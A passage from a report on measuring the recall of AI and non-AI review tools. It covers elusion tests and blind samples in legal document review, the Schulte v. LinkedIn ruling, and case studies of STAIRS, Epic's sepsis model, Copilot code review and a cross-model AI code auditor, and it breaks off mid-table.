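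|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test counts all 250,000 documents in the first column as relevant. Adding the estimated 80,000 relevant documents that nobody read gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. The mixed sample shows that 25,000 of the 250,000 weren't relevant and that people had rejected 300,000 relevant documents. Recall is therefore 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

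Statisticians call this a *stratified* sample, because it draws separately from each group and scales up each result by the group's size. Most of the drop in the example comes from the extreme assumption that 40% of the documents people rejected were relevant. If the figure were 4%, recall would be 67%.

### The 2024 comparison

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in a real lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. Ten experienced barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten broad topics, using two active-learning tools, a leading commercial product and CAL. Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who co-wrote the study, developed CAL.

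The researchers estimated the commercial tool's recall in three ways. The original reviewers read an elusion sample, other readers read the same sample, and an independent reviewer read a blind sample of documents from all the groups. The lawsuit settled before the work was complete, so blind results exist for only six topics.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other readers | Blind mixed sample |
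|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

For five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion tests gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample did. The researchers call for lawyers to stop using elusion tests. Measured by the blind sample, the commercial tool's recall was below 75% on every topic, while CAL's ranged from 56% to 93%.

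The study is good evidence that an elusion test can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from biased readers. If the original reviewers' wish to finish were the main cause, other readers should have found more relevant documents in the same samples. They found more for three of the ten topics, fewer for six, and about the same number for one. But these readers still saw only rejected documents, so they may have had the same expectations as the original reviewers. The blind sample also counted documents the barristers had misjudged, which would lower recall even if every reader were unbiased.

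The numbers are somewhat uncertain. Harbison and colleagues, a team with the same five members, report different blind results from those in the table for the same six topics. They give 88% instead of 69% for topic 3, which would make the elusion test's 89% almost exactly right, and 73% instead of 65% for topic 1. Neither paper explains the difference.

The blind sample is also no better at finding rare documents that nobody has read. O'Halloran and colleagues criticise elusion tests for using small samples, typically 2,395 documents, but their own design included only 1,600 documents that neither tool's reviewers had seen. The whole blind sample had 5,600 documents per topic, partly because it compared two tools, so their claim that the method takes no extra effort is hard to accept.

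### Evidence since 2024

A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a gap of 36 percentage points between an elusion test and a blind sample, matching the largest gap in the 2024 comparison. *Results Are In*, a summary by study co-author Keeling on the website of the software company Relativity, describes two reviews of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. In one, 24 people spent 1,123 hours using active learning. In the other, a lawyer spent 18 hours using Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool that judges each document against written instructions.

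The active-learning team's elusion test found no relevant documents among those the software had discarded, which implied a recall of 100%. A legal expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how either review had classified them. Measured against his decisions, the team's recall was 64% and the AI tool's was 88%. The team had read and wrongly rejected many of the relevant documents, which the elusion test missed because it sampled only what the software had discarded.

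The elusion rates, 3% for the team and 1% for the AI tool, would have hidden most of this difference even with all the rejected documents included. The recall figures are imprecise because the expert marked only 73 documents in the sample as relevant. Their intervals run from about 53% to 74% for the team and from 78% to 93% for the AI tool.

The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that the expert wasn't a perfect standard either. When the researchers showed him the AI tool's reasons for flagging 151 documents that he had marked as irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten. If those changes were correct, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron notes that the expert may simply have been persuaded by the tool's reasons, and that nobody tested whether they could also change his mind about documents he had marked as relevant. Reviewers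 should record their own decisions before they see the tool's explanations.

Active learning makes this blind spot worse because people reject many of the documents. When a generative AI tool classifies every document itself, all the rejected documents are in one pile, and a sample of that pile can reveal any kind of miss. But if engineers check a code review tool's reports and wrongly dismiss real defects, a sample of the changes the tool passed won't include those defects, so the team should sample the dismissed reports as well.

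Some courts have also required more than an elusion test. According to ACEDS, judges in lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices rejected defendants' plans to rely on elusion samples alone. They ordered stratified samples like the one in the chicken case. The judge in the insulin case was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' method, but found that the defendant hadn't shown that its own was reasonable.

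### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In those cases, the parties argued about how to validate a review. A 2026 California case raised the question of whether the other side is entitled to see the results at all.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking. In May, LinkedIn told them it would narrow its documents with 25 keyword searches and then use Relativity aiR to help filter out the irrelevant ones. After the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn said the tool would make the final decisions on relevance and people would check samples from each category. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that the searches left 204,444 documents for the tool to review.

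The plaintiffs asked the court for three things:

- a ban on narrowing the documents with keywords first
- an order to run the tool on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents were being searched
- disclosure of figures about the review, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three in an order signed on June 30. She declined to ban the keyword searches because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any of them were too narrow. Running the tool on everything would also have been expensive, since two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She did order the two sides to discuss the searches.

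eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons for refusing the figures. First, an earlier order in the case required each side only to disclose that it would use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched for its documents. A party has to identify a specific deficiency in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

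DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But the plaintiffs hadn't challenged that use, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The ruling also isn't evidence that the tool's recall was high, because the judge never required LinkedIn to show her an estimate.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

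Lawyers who usually represent the side handing over documents welcomed the decision. In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), Toal, Chepiga and Gotler stress that a party knows its own data best and that courts shouldn't second-guess its methods without concrete evidence of failure. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that generative AI is just another way to classify documents, so it doesn't need special rules.

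There are also practical reasons to limit these disputes. Every argument about a sample takes lawyers' time, and the law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one. Readers often disagree about relevance, so the other side can nearly always find fault with an estimate. Even Harbison and colleagues, who strongly criticise elusion tests, say recall shouldn't be an absolute standard for accepting a review.

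The requesting side's main objection is that the rule is circular. ComplexDiscovery notes that only the party holding the rejected documents can measure elusion. The plaintiffs must therefore show that something is missing before they can get the number that would help show whether anything is missing. *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* (Cameron) reports Grossman's view that the profession began using generative AI for review without testing it independently, which makes it harder for the other side to take the tool's performance on trust.

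This objection seems strong to me in one respect, because an elusion estimate was nearly all the plaintiffs needed to calculate recall.

They knew the tool would review 204,444 documents, and they could count the relevant ones they received. If LinkedIn handed over 20,000 documents and elusion was 1%, the tool's recall would be about 92%. If it handed over 2,000, recall would be about 50% at the same elusion rate. These figures ignore documents withheld as privileged and cover only the tool's part of the search. In an example from ACEDS, keyword searches find 50% of the relevant documents and a tool then finds 70% of those, so overall recall is 35%.

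### What an outsider can do

The most reliable approach is to agree on disclosure before the review begins. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte*, in which the judge refused to order LinkedIn to disclose information about its review, with *Cerebras*, in which the parties agreed to disclose much of the same information. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli welcome the *Schulte* ruling in *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) but give the same advice.

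The agreement should cover more than the elusion rate. To calculate recall and judge how far to trust it, an outsider needs to know:

- how many documents the tool found and rejected
- how many rejected documents people sampled, and how many of those were relevant
- who read the sample, and whether they knew the tool's decisions
- what keyword searches or other filters removed beforehand

A company that hires an audit firm or a software contractor could ask for the same information in its contract.

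Without an agreement, an outsider has to look for gaps in what it received. Forrest suggests checking for missing attachments, unexplained gaps in dates, and documents that appear in public records or another company's files but not in the production. Comparing the production with another party's files can also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a third party hands over 50 relevant emails it exchanged with the defendant, and 35 of them also appear in the defendant's production. The defendant's recall on such emails is about 70%, with an interval from 56% to 81%. Its recall on internal emails could be quite different, and it may have legitimately deleted some of the 15 missing emails. But a list of those 15 emails is much closer to the evidence the judge in *Schulte* asked for than a complaint about the number of documents.

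### Cost compared with the human baseline

The software team in the running example can sample its own changes whenever it likes. Suppose that in three months the tool reviews 2,600 changes, produces confirmed findings in 208 (8%) and passes the other 2,392. Engineers reread 300 of the passed changes and find defects in nine, or 3%. At that rate, the tool missed about 72 defective changes, and its recall is 74%, with an interval from 61% to 85%.

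But the engineers also miss defects. To measure how many, the team can add 100 changes in which the tool found a confirmed defect, restored to their original state and without the tool's comments. If the engineers find defects in only 60 of these, they probably missed some in the other 300 too. Dividing the 3% by 60% gives an elusion rate of 5%, which lowers the tool's recall to about 63%. Recall could be lower still if the defects the tool missed are also harder for people to find.

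Rereading these 400 changes takes 200 hours at half an hour each. The human baseline takes much less time, because the reviews already exist and the team only has to clean up the records. But a baseline usually gives only an upper bound on recall, whereas the sample measures recall on the tool's current work. A reasonable compromise is to chart the finding rate against the baseline every week and reread a sample a few times a year.

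The team can make the sample more efficient by drawing more of it from changes that are likely to contain defects, such as large ones. If a fifth of the passed changes are large, the team could still draw half of the 300 from that group. Each large change in the sample would then represent about three passed changes and each small one about 13, and the team would weight its findings by those numbers.

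Sampling requires a lot of reading when defects are rare. In the second legal example, finding 15 relevant documents would take a sample of about 7,500. At 300 documents a day, the rate that O'Halloran and colleagues use, that is 25 days of reading, and recall would still be uncertain, between 23% and 45%. If the software team's tool misses a serious defect in one of every 400 changes it passes, engineers would have to reread about 6,000 changes to find 15. That would take them 3,000 hours, and the team produces only 200 changes a week. Testing the tool on 100 planted serious defects would take far less time, though planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.

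## Cases in which recall was low and nobody noticed

In four cases between 1985 and 2026, researchers measured a tool's recall and found it much lower than the tool's output suggested. The tools were a keyword search system for lawyers, a hospital alarm and two AI code reviewers. The researchers also tried some of the checks from the earlier sections, and two of those would have made a poor tool look good.

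### STAIRS: a search that found a fifth of the documents

The classic measurement of how much a search can miss comes from a test of STAIRS, a non-AI IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words the user chose. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested it on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had assembled to defend itself in a $237 million lawsuit over the building of San Francisco's BART rail system.

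The two lawyers who had led the defence wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level.

Blair and Maron then looked for documents that the searches had missed. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how they chose where to look. If a search had required four words, they sampled documents that contained only three of them, then only two, and so on. They also added synonyms. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the searches had missed the documents. When they were sent some sets a second time, the lawyers did not change any document from relevant to irrelevant or back.

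The researchers calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents that a search returned were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents. Just one request reached the 75% recall that the lawyers required. The true recall was probably lower, because the researchers sampled only the most promising parts of the collection. They said they might not have found even half of the missed documents. If they found exactly half, recall was about 11%.

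The searches failed because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers searched for "accident", but employees who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For one request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

Narrowing a search lowered recall further. Some single words returned more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals had to require several words at once. The searcher has to think of each word, and the document has to contain it, so a five-word search has ten conditions. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, the search finds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents.

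The lawyers had little reason to suspect that recall was low. Most of the documents they received were useful, and nobody can remember everything that should turn up in 350,000 pages. Blair cites Don Swanson, who called it the "fallacy of abundance" when people find plenty of material and assume that little remains hidden. IBM also said its internal studies showed that STAIRS could reach 80% to 90% recall. Two well-known earlier tests had found that full-text search worked well, but on collections of fewer than 760 documents. The other side had settled out of court, partly because the company had convinced it that the defence had better control of the information.

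An elusion test would probably also have reassured the lawyers. As a control, Blair and Maron drew a random sample from the whole collection and found no missed documents in it. Most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents. If a search found 30 of 150, the other 120 would be 0.3% of the remaining documents. A random sample of 500 remaining documents would contain one or two relevant ones on average, and none 22% of the time.

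A historical human rate probably wouldn't have revealed the low recall either, because each request concerned a new topic and nobody knew how many relevant documents to expect. Comparing STAIRS with other search systems might not have helped. Blair quotes Gerard Salton, a leading researcher in the field, who argued in 1986 that the STAIRS result was typical of working systems and even rather good. If Salton was right, a baseline from earlier keyword searches would have made 20% recall look normal.

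### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests had shown good results, and hospitals often introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

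*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. The following table is based on the paper's figures.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
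| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Recall was 33% and precision was 12%. The model was also poor at ranking patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

Epic's results differed partly because of how it defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with predicting something they had noticed. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers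 used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

Misses were hard to notice because doctors and nurses were looking for sepsis too. When they diagnosed a patient without an alert, nobody had to ask why the model had not raised one. Staff did notice the false alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. Raising the alert threshold in response to such complaints would have lowered recall further.

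Comparing this model's alerts with the rate at which staff found sepsis could have exposed its low recall, but only if the hospital had first confirmed which alerts were correct. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, while only 6.6% of patients had sepsis, so the raw rates suggest that the model was too sensitive. But alerts for patients who had sepsis occurred in just 2.2% of stays, and dividing 2.2% by 6.6% gives a recall of at most 33%. The hospital didn't need a historical rate for this comparison, because its staff were still examining every patient.

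### What changed in the sepsis model

Other hospitals got very different results with the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a recall of 14.7% within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments.

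Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on its own patients, and that the model uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

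The researchers chose a threshold for each health system that gave a recall of 60%, so the study doesn't show what recall hospitals achieve in practice. At that recall, 13% to 26% of the alerts were correct, about twice the share for the first version. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, its recall would have been below 60%, and nobody could have calculated how far below from the number of alerts alone.

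The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them all as missed lowers recall there to about 42%.

The researchers also used a historical human rate, though not to estimate recall. They compared the share of patients with sepsis after the switch with each health system's earlier share and found no significant difference. This suggests that the new alerts hadn't changed whom clinicians tested and treated, which would have distorted the results. But the study counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered tests and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised were counted as not having it.

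Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, four years after the Michigan study's poor results were published.

### GitHub Copilot's code review

In early 2025, GitHub's AI reviewer for pull requests was available in preview. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave the reviewer seven sets of code with known security flaws. The table shows the results of the first review of each set.

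| Code | Files reviewed | Comments | Subject of the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure mobile app | 117 of 123 | 4 | Possible crashes and other ordinary bugs |
| Insecure website for training | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1 | Spelling |
| Test case for cross-site scripting | 6 of 9 | 0 | |
| Test case for SQL injection | 4 of 9 | 2 | Spelling |
| Flawed versions of the network tool Wireshark | 878 of 898 | 0 | |
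| Test case for an insecure cookie | 7 of 11 | 2 | Spelling |
| Insecure web service | 46 of 50 | 0 | |

Copilot reviewed 2,069 files and made nine comments, none of which identified a known security flaw. The study reports hundreds of flaws but no exact count, so it gives no exact recall figure.

The unusual size of the thousand-file submission can't fully explain the poor results, because Copilot also missed the flaws in the three small test cases. A tool might still do better on a normal pull request. Results also varied between runs. A second review of the web service produced seven comments, some about passwords and the handling of user input, but none named a vulnerability. The study was meant to compare Copilot with CodeQL, GitHub's rule-based security checker, but its results table has no figures for CodeQL.

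A developer who learned that Copilot had reviewed 878 files and made no comments could easily have concluded that the code was fine, though Amro and Alalfi didn't ask users what they believed. The summary did list the files Copilot had skipped. In the mobile app, one of these was the file that sets the app's permissions, a common place for security mistakes.

A separate human baseline for security defects would have exposed the problem fairly quickly. If a team's reviewers used to confirm a security defect in 0.5% of changes, and Copilot found them at the same rate, it would have only a 5% chance of reporting none in 600 changes. The team in the running example makes that many changes in three weeks. A baseline for all comments would have been less useful, because Copilot's spelling corrections would have counted as findings.

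### What later versions of Copilot do

GitHub has since rebuilt the tool. GitHub (2025) announced a preview that looks at the rest of the project as well as the changed code, and said CodeQL security checks would follow. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) reports that the tool now gathers this context by itself and makes fewer unhelpful comments.

The tool comments more than it did in the 2025 study. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it comments in 71% of reviews. In live use, GitHub tracks whether developers give a comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and whether they fix the flagged problem before merging, but neither measure can reveal defects the tool missed. GitHub also tests the tool on known code problems, which could measure recall, but it doesn't publish the result.

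*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about the current version of Copilot. In a November 2026 test, researchers gave Copilot's comments to two AI coding agents and had them repair pull requests that broke rules. The comments didn't significantly change how many violations the agents repaired. On five pull requests with nothing wrong, each agent edited the code in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments. The test wasn't about security, and the researchers didn't give Copilot custom instructions, which teams can add.

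Other AI reviewers now find many security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability. It did not test Copilot. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, and 23 of the vulnerabilities were missed by all eight models. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation.

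The study also found that a specialised tool can have lower recall than the general one it replaces. Recall was 8.3 percentage points lower with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin than with the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because the plugin more often reported nothing. A similar security tool from Anthropic raised recall by 7.7 points, at a higher cost.

### An AI auditor for programs that had passed their tests

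Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied CrossAudit, a system in which one AI model writes code and a model from a different company decides whether to block it. Using different companies' models is meant to make the review more independent. This was a laboratory test with no users who could be misled, but many organisations now combine automated tests with an AI reviewer in much the same way.

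Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python exercises. Some of the tests for each exercise were visible to the model and the rest were hidden. Of the 1,080 programs, 60 failed the visible tests, 110 passed those but failed the hidden ones, and 910 passed both. Dong used the 110 programs to measure recall and a random 150 of the 910 to measure false alarms.

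The visible tests had already removed 60 of the 170 faulty programs, and the 110 that remained were hard to catch. A single reading by the auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, blocked 10.7% of the 110 on average. At least one of eight readings blocked 33 of them, or 30.0%. Together, the visible tests and the eight readings caught 93 of the 170 faulty programs, or 55%.

Some of the 110 may not have been defective in any useful sense. Three models missed 57 of them in all twenty readings. Two AI models judged that in 44 of these 57, the written instructions didn't determine the answer the hidden test expected. This is weak evidence, because no human checked the judgements and one of the models had run the study. But if the judgements are right, some of the apparent misses were due to faults in the instructions rather than in the auditor.

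The false-alarm rates are essential for interpreting recall. The table gives the share of programs that at least one reading blocked.

| Auditor | Defective programs blocked | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, with one extra instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% |

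An auditor that blocked 16% of programs at random would have caught about 16% of the defective ones, so catching 30% is less impressive than it seems. The extra instruction to look for what the visible tests didn't cover doubled Terra's recall but more than doubled its false alarms. In a smaller experiment, the instruction didn't clearly increase the share of programs that passed the hidden tests after revision.

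A human baseline could reveal this low recall only if it was measured on code that had already passed similar tests, because older reviews would also include the easy defects that tests now catch.

Planted defects would have misled a team about the auditor's recall. Dong also had the auditor read 92 programs with planted defects, and it blocked 90 of them. The auditor caught 33 natural defects, so the seeding formula puts the total number of natural defects at 33 × 92 ÷ 90, or about 34. The team would have concluded that the auditor had missed one natural defect when it had missed 77.

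### Recall lost by changing the model

When Dong replaced Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, the number of defective programs blocked in eight readings fell from 33 to four, a drop of 26.4 percentage points in the share blocked. Sonnet was checking code written by Haiku, a weaker model from the same company. A team could see the same effect if its vendor changed the model behind a review tool, although Dong's change was not an upgrade from one version of an auditor to the next.

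The result doesn't show that Sonnet is worse at noticing problems. The auditor grades each finding as advisory or serious enough to block the program, and Sonnet gave many more advisory grades. Counting both grades, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and Terra 34.5%, though Sonnet also flagged more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). The system also ran Sonnet at low randomness, so its eight readings were nearly identical and repetition added little. With a single reading, the gap was only 10.1 points.

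GPT-6 Astra blocked 32.7% of the defective programs in four readings and raised false alarms on 10.7% of the correct ones, so the result does not show that stronger models are generally worse at this job.

A control chart would have shown the switch from Terra to Sonnet immediately, but a team might have welcomed the drop in blocked programs. At the measured rates, Terra would block about 179 of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, and Sonnet about 34. Of the 145 fewer blocks, 116 would have been false alarms. Developers would have noticed far fewer interruptions, but the auditor would also have caught 29 fewer defective programs.

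The elusion rate, the share of passed programs that were defective, would have risen only from 9.2% with Terra (77 of 841) to 10.8% with Sonnet (106 of 986). A team that reread 300 passed programs couldn't reliably tell these rates apart. It would have to combine the sample with the number of confirmed findings to see that recall had fallen from 30% to 4%.

The overlap between the two models would have given a useful warning. One model blocked 33 defective programs and the other blocked four, with one program in common, so Chapman's formula estimates a total of 84, compared with a true total of 110. An estimate based on a single match is very uncertain, but this one suggests that most of the defects had been missed. Repeated readings by Terra would have been less helpful, because a curve fitted to its eight readings levels off at 31.5%, as if there were almost nothing left to find.

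An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the study under Dong's direction. Hidden tests determined which programs were defective, so the recall figures don't depend on the agent's judgement. The figures come from one collection of short exercises, so they are a poor guide to recall on a company's own code.

### Financial auditing

None of these cases comes from financial auditing. The largest UK audit firms did not formally monitor how their tools affected audit quality, so a tool could have had 20% recall without anyone measuring it. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence about how much such tools miss.

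Another of Dong's experiments, which used material closer to audit evidence, tested whether CrossAudit could find wrong numbers in reports of scientific results. A rule-based check compared each report with a results file and a log. It caught all 49 errors in which the records disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct result from the code, although two of its findings were based on wrong calculations.

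A tool that only matches ledger entries to invoices could likewise catch every typing error and still miss every false invoice that someone had entered correctly.

### Which checks would have caught each case

An asterisk in the table marks an answer that comes from the researchers' own data. The other answers are judgements.

| Check | STAIRS | Epic, version 1 | Copilot, early 2025 | AI auditor | Switch to Sonnet |
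|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Unlikely, because every request was new | Yes, with confirmed alerts* | Yes, with a separate rate for security | Only with reviews of code that had passed similar tests | Yes, with confirmed findings |
| Control chart | No, poor from the start | No, poor from the start | No, poor from the start | No, poor from the start | Yes, but the drop might look like progress |
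| Replay of known defects | Only if the documents used unexpected words | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Planted defects | Only if the documents used unexpected words | Not practical | Yes* | No* | Not tested |
| Overlap with a second reviewer | Partly, because both might search for the same words | Yes, with clinicians* | Yes, with a security specialist | Roughly, with another company's model* | Roughly, with the old model* |
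| Rereading a random sample | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes, if readers run extra tests | Yes for recall, but not for elusion alone |

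## What to do when a check raises an alarm

An alarm shows that the finding rate has changed, but not why. The tool may have stopped finding defects, some of its reviews may have crashed, or the programmers may have had a month of small, simple changes. A team can avoid a lot of rereading by first testing the explanations that are easiest to check.

### Five steps in order of cost

| Step | Explanation it can rule out | Typical effort |
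|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the work submitted with the work the tool read in full | The tool skipped or cut off some of the work | Minutes |
| 2. Recalculate the expected rate for the current case mix | The work is of a different kind | An hour |
| 3. List changes to the prompt, reporting threshold and model version | Someone knowingly changed the tool | An hour, plus any wait for the vendor |
| 4. Rerun a fixed set of known defects | The tool has lost recall on familiar defects | A few hours |
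| 5. Have people re-review a blind sample | The tool misses defects of a kind that the fixed set lacks | Days |

If all five explanations fail, the work has probably become cleaner.

In the first step, a log entry that marks a review as finished isn't enough to show that the review ran properly. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the AI system the internet company uses to search its own code for security flaws. A temporary error at the model provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text instead of an error code, and the software records an empty run as a success. Cloudflare's system labels every search "shallow" if it finds nothing, and runs it again. A code review tool finds nothing in most changes, so a team would probably rerun only the reviews that ended unusually fast.

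The second step should use the human reviewers' rates for each kind of work, not the tool's own. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from the history of open-source projects and found that AI reviewers' bug detection dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. If a team moves the tool to harder code and calculates the expected rate from the tool's past results there, that rate will already reflect the tool's low recall.

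An unchanged version number in the third step doesn't rule out a change in the tool. According to Cloudflare, providers can change a model's randomness, caching and effort budget within one version. The team can detect such a change by rerunning the tool on the fixed set of known defects, if it saved the result for each defect when it adopted the tool.

### An alarm that proves real

Suppose the finding rate in the running example falls from 8% to 4%. Over four weeks, the tool has confirmed findings in 32 of 800 changes instead of the usual 64.

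All 800 changes reached the tool, and no review was unusually short. But 640 were small and only 160 were large. The earlier reviewers found defects in 4% of small changes and 16% of large ones, so the team should have expected about 51 findings, or 6.4%. The mix of small and large changes therefore explains 1.6 percentage points of the four-point gap. With an expected rate of 6.4%, chance would produce 32 or fewer findings less than 1% of the time.

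The vendor's release notes show that it switched to a new model at the start of the four weeks. The new model may be the cause, so the team reruns the tool on the 192 old changes with known defects. The tool found 130 of these defects when the team adopted it, and it finds 84 now. It misses 52 that it used to find and finds six that it used to miss. If the new model were as good as the old one, those 58 defects would split about evenly between the two groups.

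Applying the same loss to the expected rate gives 6.4% × 84 ÷ 130, or 4.1%, which is almost exactly the rate the team observed. Case mix and lost recall account for the whole drop, so the team can skip the blind sample and start fixing the problem.

### An alarm that proves harmless

Some months later, with recall back at its old level, the tool has produced confirmed findings in only 60 of 1,200 changes, or 5%. The mix of changes is normal, so the team expected 96. Every change reached the tool, nobody has changed its settings, and it still finds 129 of the 192 known defects.

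Either the work has improved or the tool is missing something new. Engineers reread 300 of the passed changes, mixed with others so that they can't tell which ones the tool passed, and find defects in seven, compared with nine in a similar sample from when the tool was working normally. If the 36 absent findings were defects the tool had missed, engineers who catch 60% of defects should have found about 15, and would find seven or fewer only about 2% of the time.

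The cause is a new program that checks for missing values while programmers type. According to its log, they corrected such errors in 41 changes before submitting them, and these errors account for almost all of the shortfall in findings. The team lowers the expected rate for that type of defect, records the reason and does not change the AI review tool.

### Choosing a response to low recall

If recall on the known defects falls after a model change, the obvious response is to roll back to the old model and rerun those defects to confirm that recall has returned. Rolling back may not be possible if the vendor has withdrawn the old version.

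It also makes sense for the team to return the riskiest changes to human reviewers as soon as the alarm sounds, before anyone knows the cause. Large changes were a fifth of the work in those four weeks but accounted for half of the expected findings. People would need to review about 40 of them a week. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers are less effective on larger and more varied changes.

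Restoring the tool doesn't catch defects in the changes it has already passed. At its old recall, it would have found defects in about 19 more of the 800 changes. The team can first run the restored tool on the 768 passed changes, which takes little human time, and then have people reread those that affect payments or security.

If the team has no better version to go back to, it can change the prompt, raise the tool's effort or add a different reviewer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompts that encouraged the model to explore the code raised bug detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Newer models made a larger difference. The best detection rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% over five months of releases in 2026.

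### More effort or a different model

Many AI models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models at three effort settings. Each model reviewed the same 90 AI-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, most of them for failing stricter tests.

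| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
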